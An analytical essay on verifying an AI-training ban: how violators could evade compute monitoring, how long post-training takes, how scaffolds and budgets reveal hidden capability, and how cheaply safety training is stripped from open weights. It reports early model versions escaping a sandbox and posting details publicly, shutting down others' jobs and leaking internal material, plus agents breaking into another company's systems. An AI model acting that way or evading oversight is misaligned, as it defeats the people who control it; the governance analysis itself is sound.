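Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. Seferis and Fist compare the problem with money laundering, in which criminals break a large payment into small ones that banks don't have to report. A developer could train a model as a series of smaller jobs, each starting from the previous job's weights, and give the jobs to different cloud companies. It could run parts of the training in several places at once and combine the results. Or it could disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation.

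Seferis and Fist propose adding up each customer's jobs instead of judging them one at a time. They expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be able to host frontier training. These companies would check who their customers are and report jobs well below the legal limit, for example any job above 10²⁴ operations when the limit is 10²⁶. Software would then total each customer's jobs over every possible stretch of time, so a series of small jobs would count the same as one large job. Jobs that run in parallel have to exchange large amounts of data, which ordinary training doesn't need to send outside its data centre. A customer could disguise a job by adding other activity, but the job would still have to perform all the operations that training needs.

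The reasoning is persuasive for companies that cooperate, but so far the method is only a design. Seferis and Fist note that the published data on cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so nobody has shown how many false alarms the method would raise. It would also do little to detect a government training a model in its own undeclared data centre.

They also don't claim to make evasion impossible. They aim to slow an evader to three years or more, by which time they expect other developers to have moved well ahead. That reassurance doesn't apply under a ban like MIRI's. If the ban works, other developers stop advancing, and a forbidden model that took three years is still more capable than anything they are allowed to build. The delay would still give inspectors more time to find it.

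Seferis and Fist see one way to defeat their method, which is to train in separate parts that exchange almost no data. In the experiments they cite, researchers cut traffic between sites about 500-fold, but only for small models spread over four sites.

MIRI has since changed its draft because of this possibility. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a violator could have spread the work over many sites, each too small to need registering. Such training was already illegal under the draft, but the owner of any one site could have denied taking part. The revised text also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In MIRI's simulations, the change nearly doubles a violator's costs and forces it to use five times as many sites. These figures are extrapolated from published experiments to an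 untried scale, and a determined state could pay double. The number of people involved is probably the greater obstacle. MIRI estimates that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it.

### Which date gives the most warning

An agreement designed to protect warning time should count a training run as complete when it produces its first dangerous checkpoint. From then on the holder can use the model, copy it or continue training it elsewhere, even if the planned run is unfinished. Inspectors can't see that moment in a hidden run, so they need a signal that reliably comes before it. The best candidate is the total compute that has gone into a set of weights, counted from the start of pretraining across every site, owner and stage. The limit on that total should be low enough to leave a margin before the first dangerous checkpoint.

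The MIRI draft already has the low compute limit and requires approval before a run starts. It would need a rule that compute already spent on a model still counts when its weights move to another site. Distillation is harder to cover. Counting the teacher's compute toward every distilled model would put many harmless small models over the limit, so an authority might count it only when the teacher was itself illegal.

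Stopping a run before it ends may not prevent a dangerous model, because developers save checkpoints during training. Suppose inspectors arrive on day 60 of a secret 100-day run. By the threefold yearly trend, the latest checkpoint is only five or six months of progress behind the planned final model. Stopping the run then probably prevents a dangerous model if the developer was aiming just past the danger line. If it was aiming far past the line, a dangerous checkpoint may already exist, and switching off the chips would not remove it. The inspectors would then need to find out what the developer saved and where the copies went.

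## How long post-training, testing and release take

The few dates that companies have published or let slip suggest that a developer takes one to seven months to get a model from the end of pretraining to its first outside users. A violator could be quicker, because companies spend part of that time on refusal training, safety tests and product work that a secret project could skip. Release dates also don't show how early a company's own staff start using a model.

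### Dates for five models

Developers rarely announce the day pretraining ends. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 had finished training "in August or so" of 2022, four years earlier. Staff were already asking it questions in the first week, and OpenAI released it in March 2023.

OpenAI spent much of the time between training GPT-4 and releasing it on safety. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes six months of repeated alignment work (training a model to behave as its developer intends), which included an extra reward for safe answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. According to Brockman, it launched ChatGPT on an older model in November 2022 partly so that its systems for serving a chatbot to the public would be ready for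 GPT-4. Demand broke most of those systems, including the login page.

The gap was much shorter for GPT-5.5. By 25 March 2026 OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected a "very strong model" in "a few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which relayed a report on a staff memo. OpenAI released the model on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Pretraining may have ended some time before the memo, so the gap was at least about a month.

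| Model | End of pretraining | First internal use | Outside testing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About August 2022 | Within about a week | In the months before release | March 2023 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | January 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | By 25 March 2026, from a press report | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 23 April 2026 |
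| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Not disclosed | 24 February 2026 | Before release, dates not disclosed | 7 April 2026, to selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Announced as a plan on 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, to a limited set of organisations first |

Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest record of use before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, dates the first internal use to 24 February. Selected partners got access 42 days later. Staff started with an early version, and Anthropic changed how it was training the model several times in response to what they saw, so the model was already doing work for the company before its training was over.

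Anthropic had held that early version back for 24 hours while several teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. It had let staff start using previous models as soon as tests during training showed that a saved version was ready. The company later concluded that the 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when people used the model for long tasks.

OpenAI has not disclosed when each stage of GPT-6 Astra's development ended. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, dates the newest web pages to about May 2026 and the newest training data of any kind to 6 August. Some training probably took place after 6 August, within four weeks of the release. If the pages from May went into pretraining, everything after pretraining took about four months at most. This is only a guess, because developers can also add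 new text after pretraining.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tests of Astra over "the past few days" before the night of 6 August. That night, the company concluded from them that it could not rule out a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. A model at this level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person's help. OpenAI had confirmed the finding by 1 September and began releasing Astra on 3 September. A version with the dangerous ability therefore existed at least four weeks before any customer could use Astra.

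### How much time companies give to testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. It spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Both articles rely on the one Financial Times story. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

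Part of the fall may reflect a change in when testing happens. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specification (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), and Anthropic tested Mythos Preview throughout post-training. A company that has already tested a series of checkpoints has less to find out at the end. Shorter testing has also coincided with more frequent releases. GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*).

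OpenAI's recent statements put more weight on taking time. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks to strengthen its protections. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model down specifically because of cyber risk.

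The same company chose both the reported cut in 2025 and the delay in 2026. The length of testing depends on what managers, customers and regulators will accept, so it is weak evidence of how fast someone who answered to none of them could go.

### What happens in post-training

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the open-weight models V3 and R1, has published more about its post-training than most AI developers. It made a trial model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of V3, rewarding the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

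DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples to imitate. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the model kept improving throughout training and began to reflect on its steps and try other approaches. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on example answers, which fixed much of this.

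Newer models practise on longer tasks, which simple programs alone can't score. Each stage of reinforcement learning for *Thomson* (2026), a recent family of models, used 32 chips just to run a second model that graded the answers. OpenAI told reporters that it gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

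Much of this work is inference, because the model has to generate each attempt before it can be scored. The attempts are independent, so a developer can spread them over many machines with fairly little communication between them. Monitors looking for the heavy traffic of pretraining could mistake this part for a chatbot serving customers. The chips that adjust the weights still have to exchange a lot of data.

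### From 512 chips to more than 100,000

DeepSeek's post-training was small. It used 512 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, reports that R1-Zero took about 198 hours on these chips and R1 about 80. Preparing the example answers took another 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour).

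Post-training took about 147,000 GPU-hours, or twelve days on the 512-chip cluster. DeepSeek put the full training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU-hours, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on fact-checking AI-written reports. Post-training therefore added about 5 percent, not counting DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which included a rehearsal on a smaller model with 30 billion weights. Training V3 on the same 512 chips would have taken seven and a half months.

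Comparing these figures with treaty limits requires converting hours into FLOP. The European Commission's method multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the average share of that speed in use. If V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues estimate, its chips ran at about 30 percent of their top speed. At the same share, the post-training of R1 took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the limit of 10²³ in MIRI's draft treaty. The 80-hour run alone would have taken about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the limit and would only need approval.

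A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the draft leaves unregistered, would need about a year for the whole sequence and three and a half months for the 80-hour run. It might not be able to do either, because V3's weights alone would fill more than half of its memory and training has to store much more. A violator trying to match DeepSeek's pace would need a cluster 32 times as large. That is tiny compared with a modern data centre, but an inspector who registers clusters properly should find it.

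Training a small model in one skill costs far less. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training a model to search for information and write research reports. The training took 750 GPU-hours, or about four days on eight older chips, and the whole project cost about $1,700. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a similar project, DeepScaleR, at 3,800 GPU-hours and $4,500. No monitoring system is likely to notice work on this scale. However, neither project started from a frontier model, and the same method would cost far more on a much larger model.

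Some companies now use far more compute for post-training. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, in its largest run so far, but hasn't disclosed how much of that was reinforcement learning. In August it described its next large reinforcement-learning run as the largest it had planned so far, and it restarted that run on the 28th, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at full speed would pass MIRI's post-training limit in 17 minutes.

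Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than the original developer used to pretrain the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). This claim comes from a consultancy's blog and needs some caution, but the general direction is not in much doubt. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and got eighteen months of improvement from post-training alone.

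There is little public evidence on how much large reinforcement-learning runs achieve, as the research institute Epoch AI has pointed out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) is one controlled study of how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent to about 28 percent as the budget grew, and that small departures from the best share made little difference. The models studied had fewer than a billion weights, so applying the result to frontier models is a guess, but it is a more useful guess than DeepSeek's 5 percent for a developer who wants the most from a budget.

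Suppose a violator has a total budget of 10²⁵ FLOP and keeps a quarter of it for reinforcement learning. At 30 percent of top speed, that quarter would take about ten days on 10,000 H100s, about fourteen weeks on 1,000, and more than sixteen years on 16.

The second premise of the late-detection argument is that the remaining steps need little compute and leave little to detect. This is therefore true only if the violator does modest post-training. A violator that copies DeepSeek needs a few hundred chips for two weeks. To compete with the leading companies' best models, it probably needs thousands of chips for weeks, and monitors who can detect pretraining should be able to detect that too.

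A small run is easiest to hide inside a company that is doing a lot of other AI work. Epoch AI compared three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used a minority of each company's research and development compute. A run on a few hundred chips would hardly stand out among the other experiments. A strict ban would remove much of that cover by requiring a declared purpose for every experiment above the approval level, but Daley's milder bargain would leave it in place.

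### What a violator could leave out

A violator doesn't need to train its model to refuse harmful requests. Developers can already skip this step, and Anthropic kept a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview, with no safeguards, for its own tests. OpenAI's preparations for Astra included extra refusal training, software that looks for misuse, and monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers. Outsiders would wait several weeks for that work, but a violator whose only users were its own staff could skip most of it.

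A secret project could also skip the work of turning the model into a public product, such as building a login system, lowering the cost of serving millions of people, and writing a system card. It would have reason to avoid outside testers, who could expose it. Readable reasoning is useful but not essential, so even R1-Zero might be good enough for some purposes.

But a violator still has to teach the model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. It also has to test what the model can do, because an untested model may fail at the critical moment and a government would be very unlikely to rely on one for an attack. It needs chips to run the model and scaffolding that lets the model act on real systems, though it could build the scaffolding beforehand and test it on a weaker model.

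A violator also can't skip all the safety work. Early versions of Mythos Preview caused a few dozen significant incidents inside Anthropic. One was told to end a test job and shut down other people's jobs too. Another, asked in a test to escape from a sealed computer and message a researcher, did so and then posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites. A third published internal material against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Public posts like these could expose a secret project to the governments looking for it. A violator would have to spend time controlling the model or else keep it cut off from the internet, which would limit its uses.

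### A minimal schedule

The schedule below illustrates how long the remaining steps might take a violator, counted from the end of pretraining. The low values assume a team as skilled as DeepSeek's that prepared its tasks, grading software and tools in advance. The high values assume a competent team that prepared less and does a larger reinforcement-learning run. Several entries are assumptions not based on published figures.

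| Step | Low | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching the model to follow instructions | 1 day | 2 weeks | Low: DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU-hours take ten hours on 512 chips. High: assumption |
| Reinforcement learning | 12 days | 14 weeks | Low: DeepSeek's two runs. High: 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s |
| Finding out what the model can do | 3 days | 4 weeks | Low: OpenAI's first tests of Astra's cyber skills. High: the time it then took to confirm them |
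| Connecting tools and setting up chips to run it | 2 days | 4 weeks | Assumption |
| Failed runs and repairs | None | 6 weeks | Assumption |
| Total | 18 days | 30 weeks | |

The low total is shorter than the month or more that OpenAI took with GPT-5.5, and the high total is about the same as the seven months it took with GPT-4. This suggests the range isn't absurd, but it doesn't confirm either figure, because a violator's circumstances would be very different from a company's.

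The steps can overlap, so the low total could fall further. A team that tested checkpoints and connected tools while reinforcement learning was still running might finish in about two weeks. More chips would also help, and a violator that had just finished pretraining would have thousands of them. But the time wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of chips, because each round of adjustments has to wait for the model to finish its attempts, and long tasks take a while however many machines are working on them.

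Errors in the other direction are just as likely. DeepSeek's twelve days cover only the runs that worked, which one of the strongest teams in the field did after months or years of practice. A group that had copied its methods from published papers would probably lose time on mistakes that DeepSeek had already made. The schedule also overstates how much time defenders have, because it treats the model as useless until the last step. A violator that wanted to speed up its own AI research could start using the model after the first week or two while continuing to train it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

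Reinforcement learning takes two-thirds of the low total and nearly half of the high one, and it needs the most chips of any step. A government that learned of a secret run just after pretraining would therefore do best to seize the cluster. If it did so in the first week, the violator would have a model that could follow instructions but had little of the training that makes current models good at long, difficult tasks. If the violator had planned to keep improving the model for a year or more, as SemiAnalysis believes OpenAI did with GPT-4o, seizing the chips would also prevent those later gains.

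The low total is within the IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium compounds, and both estimates are for a violator who has everything ready. If monitors checked computing clusters monthly, as the IAEA aims to check such uranium, they would often find the work already finished on the low schedule, but would have about six months left on the high schedule.

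## Capability gained after training: tools, prompting and longer reasoning

People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training, even though its weights stay fixed. A violator that has connected its new model to tools and run some first tests can use it, but probably hasn't found the best way to do so. Months later, the same model may solve problems it failed on the first day because someone has written better software around it, let it reason for longer or improved the prompt. This process is called elicitation, and nobody can be certain when it is finished.

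### Ways to get more from the same weights

Tools let a model check its work as well as act. For example, a model that can run code can discover that its program fails and fix it. Scaffolding determines what the model reads before each step, what it keeps from earlier steps and what happens after a mistake. ReAct, a basic scaffold, is a loop in which the model takes an action, reads the result and picks the next action. Multi-agent set-ups divide a task among several copies of a model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested one in which a planner breaks the task into parts, an actor carries them out, and a rater reviews the work and can ask for changes.

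Users can also use more inference on a problem, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best one. Anyone who has the weights can tune the model a little further, for example to use a new tool. Of all these methods, only tuning would count as training under MIRI's draft treaty.

Training a model can't always replace a scaffold, the software that runs around it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to perform as well without a scaffold as models of the same size did with one. The trained models fell short, although larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. A model that answers after little reasoning can do only a limited amount of computation, while a scaffold that runs a search can continue for as long as the problem needs. The formal argument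 depends on an unproven assumption in complexity theory, but the experiments are consistent with it. An inspector who tests a model without a scaffold could therefore miss capabilities it has with one.

### The compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point improvement on a mathematics test may not represent the same progress as a ten-point improvement on a medical one. To compare the improvements that techniques produce on different tests, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them into the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C.

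Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates after its developers tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests the tuning was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The table gives this and three other estimates from the same survey.

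| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time tuning, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a model to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times as much |
| An agent that searches through possible steps and reviews them | Over 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times as much |
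| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times as much |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, 1 percent is 10²² FLOP, and the draft requires no approval for runs below that level. A developer could therefore apply most of these techniques to a permitted model without seeking approval.

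The figures are old and rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose tests that favored their own methods. A gain can also look enormous on a test where extra training barely helps. One of their own estimates came out at 1.2 million, and they say some of the figures in that set seem implausibly high. Many techniques help with only one kind of task, and the gains from several of them probably don't multiply. The measure also fails for tasks that no bare model can do at all, such as breaking into a real network.

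A later estimate covers reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve relating the test scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their training compute, then uses it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning-trained successor, o1. On a test of advanced science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to the compute.

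For the Anthropic models, about half the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model think for longer when answering. Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which models share the same pretraining. About a tenth of the tests it looked at showed essentially no improvement. On tasks where the gain is tenfold, using these methods would immediately use up a tenfold safety margin in a compute limit.

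### How much better scaffolding adds

Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web and reading files. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained the most on the harder tasks, although Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffold. The multi-agent scaffold beat the basic one for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. The basic scaffold also had slightly different tools, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the scaffold's effect.

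METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found a much smaller gain. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether two commercial coding products, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, could handle longer tasks than METR's simple general scaffolds. In repeated resampling of the results, Claude Code beat one scaffold, a simple loop, about half the time (50.7 percent), and Codex beat the other only 14.5 percent of the time. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR notes that companies built these products for users who check in on the work, and its test has no such user.

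Some of the gains that researchers credit to scaffolding may come from spending more. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that scaffolds ranked in the same order by score as by cost on one set of puzzle games. According to *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), several studies have found that elaborate scaffolds lose their advantage over simple methods given the same budget. Most likely, a competent basic scaffold provides most of the benefit on many tasks, and the big jumps come from fixing a bad set-up or paying for more inference.

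An older model can also become more capable without further training because other people's models have improved. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. With the best scaffolds, it outscored the much larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four tests. The method worked best where the scaffold could turn the reasoning into fixed rules, so it may do less for open-ended work.

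### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs every model in the same plain scaffold, the Standard harness, so that scores are comparable.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once it grew too long. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3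 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only a sixth as many tokens.

GPT-6 Astra showed the same effect in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness at a cost of about $26,000. In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed for its model, it scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000, and 96.7 percent even with reasoning set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the same games came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. Many reports compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 percent instead.

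Both of Astra's scores date from its launch, so they don't show a model improving over time. The second harness also uses the kind of settings that OpenAI already used in its own products, so much of the jump seems to come from removing a handicap. Inspectors may still face that handicap, because a developer knows how it trained its model and which settings suit it, while inspectors testing another developer's weights may have to guess. With a generic scaffold, they could report 62.7 percent for a model that can score 99.9 percent when its owner runs it.

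### What a larger budget reveals

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how models perform with far larger token budgets than a normal evaluation allows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven tests. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 points on a test of expert-level mathematics, and a larger increase added about as much on a broad exam of expert knowledge. Extra tokens added less than half a point on a medical test and on a software-engineering test that already had a generous budget. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets than older ones.

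Cyberattack tests are among those on which models do better with a larger token budget. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on short hacking tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks they could complete four times out of five from roughly 2 hours of a skilled person's work to 14. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that this length doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, the gain from the larger budget equals about 13 months of progress. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

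Epoch AI's recent work on mathematics shows how a spending cap can hide what a model can do. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test made of 68 of the most significant problems among the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, and four other leading models solved none.

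Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts, the same model solved five problems. It solved the original two every time, in ten attempts altogether. It solved the other three in only a third to a half of its attempts, and each of those successes cost between $363 and $1,384, which is above the $300 cap. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, and the model still didn't solve the other 63 problems.

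Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source by 29 October. Many came from a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, so the count doesn't measure how much more anyone could get from Astra.

### Capability discovered late

Sometimes a model can already do something that nobody has asked it to do. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a research problem from another of Epoch AI's collections of open problems. Epoch AI then tested other models on the problem in its own scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve it at least some of the time.

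In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of the ten results in an ordinary chat window. Their users had the advantage of knowing that the problem was within reach, and finding out which questions a model can answer is often a large part of the work.

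After its training run ended, a violator would also have to find out everything its model could do, which tasks needed a special scaffold, and how much inference each task would take. If a government learned of the run that week, the violator would still be exploring the model. Part of the danger would therefore arrive after post-training ended, giving the government more time to respond.

Nobody has measured how long this extra time would last, and counting on much of it would be risky. Changing two settings was enough to triple Sol's score. A violator could build and test scaffolds on older models while the new one was still training. The new model could also help build them, since Astra wrote its own planners and search programs for each game when ARC Prize let it run code.

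Improvements made after training can also undermine an agreement when the model is lawful. Suppose a developer trains a model below the limit, and inspectors test it and find nothing alarming. A year later somebody builds a better scaffold, or inference becomes cheap enough to run the model a hundred times longer, and it can now plan an attack that it failed to plan before. Nobody has trained anything new, so there is no run to detect. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that monitoring large training runs would miss cheap improvements made afterwards. Many more people could make those improvements than could afford to train a frontier model.

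### What a single evaluation can prove

An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that a model is safe. A model that breaks into a test network several times has that ability and will keep it, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with those tools, that budget and those instructions.

AISI recommends measuring how a model's score changes as the budget grows. If the curve has flattened, increasing the same budget further probably won't help. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound. Hacking tests therefore give the least reliable reassurance, because their curves were still rising, and hacking is one of the abilities that worry governments most. A flat curve isn't conclusive either, because it applies to only one harness. Astra never got past 62.7 percent in the Standard harness at any reasoning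 setting, but a different harness took its score almost to the top.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that evaluators use the best techniques available at the time, and that developers add protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, leaving a "safety buffer". In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and treated a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. Based on the AISI figures, evaluators who cleared a model with a budget of 2.5 million tokens may need a buffer large enough to allow for it handling tasks seven times as long with 50 million.

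An agreement could also make any clearance expire, so that inspectors retest a model every few months with newer scaffolds and larger budgets. This would work best when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company could restrict or withdraw it after a bad result. If the developer had published the weights, governments could use the same result only to learn what to prepare for.

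## Removing safety training from open or stolen weights

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo this with further training. In 2023 researchers removed the refusals from one of Meta's models for less than $200, and a year later others did the same to a newer one for less than $2.50. A state that steals a lawful developer's model, or a group that downloads a published one, should therefore expect to use it without the refusals. Teaching a model something it never learned takes longer and needs good data and skilled people.

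### Why refusals are easy to remove

During pretraining, a model learns from whatever the text contains, including any dangerous material. Safety training comes later and mostly teaches the model when not to use what it knows. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that post-training only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and that those abilities are extremely hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, rarely changes these underlying abilities. Earlier research quoted by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compares its effect to a "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. Someone who wants the dangerous knowledge back therefore only has to undo the safety training.

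Besides safety training, a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and ban customers. These protections are separate software, so a stolen copy of the weights doesn't include them, and people who download published weights can leave them out. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at most hope to make this too much trouble.

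Removing safety training has so far taken very little effort. Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards, so many users don't have to do the work themselves. A business can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when it tunes the model for an ordinary purpose.

### What it costs in time and money

Meta published Llama 2-Chat in 2023 after investing heavily in safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid that training with a single GPU (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). The largest version, with 70 billion weights, then refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests and kept its general ability on two standard tests.

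According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, it took 45 minutes on one GPU, or 30 with newer methods. For the version with 8 billion weights, it took five minutes, or one with the newer methods. One person can also do the work once and share the result with everyone else who has the same model.

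Counting compute cannot detect the removal of safety training. An H100 running at full speed for 45 minutes performs less than 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is less than one three-thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. The largest open models today have many more weights than Llama 3 and don't fit on one GPU, so the 2024 prices don't apply to them directly. But even if the cost were a thousand times higher, it would be only $2,500.

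Later research has focused on whether a model stays useful once it stops refusing, because careless tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too incompetent to help. OpenAI tested this on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that they brought refusals close to zero while the model kept its scores on general tests such as advanced science questions.

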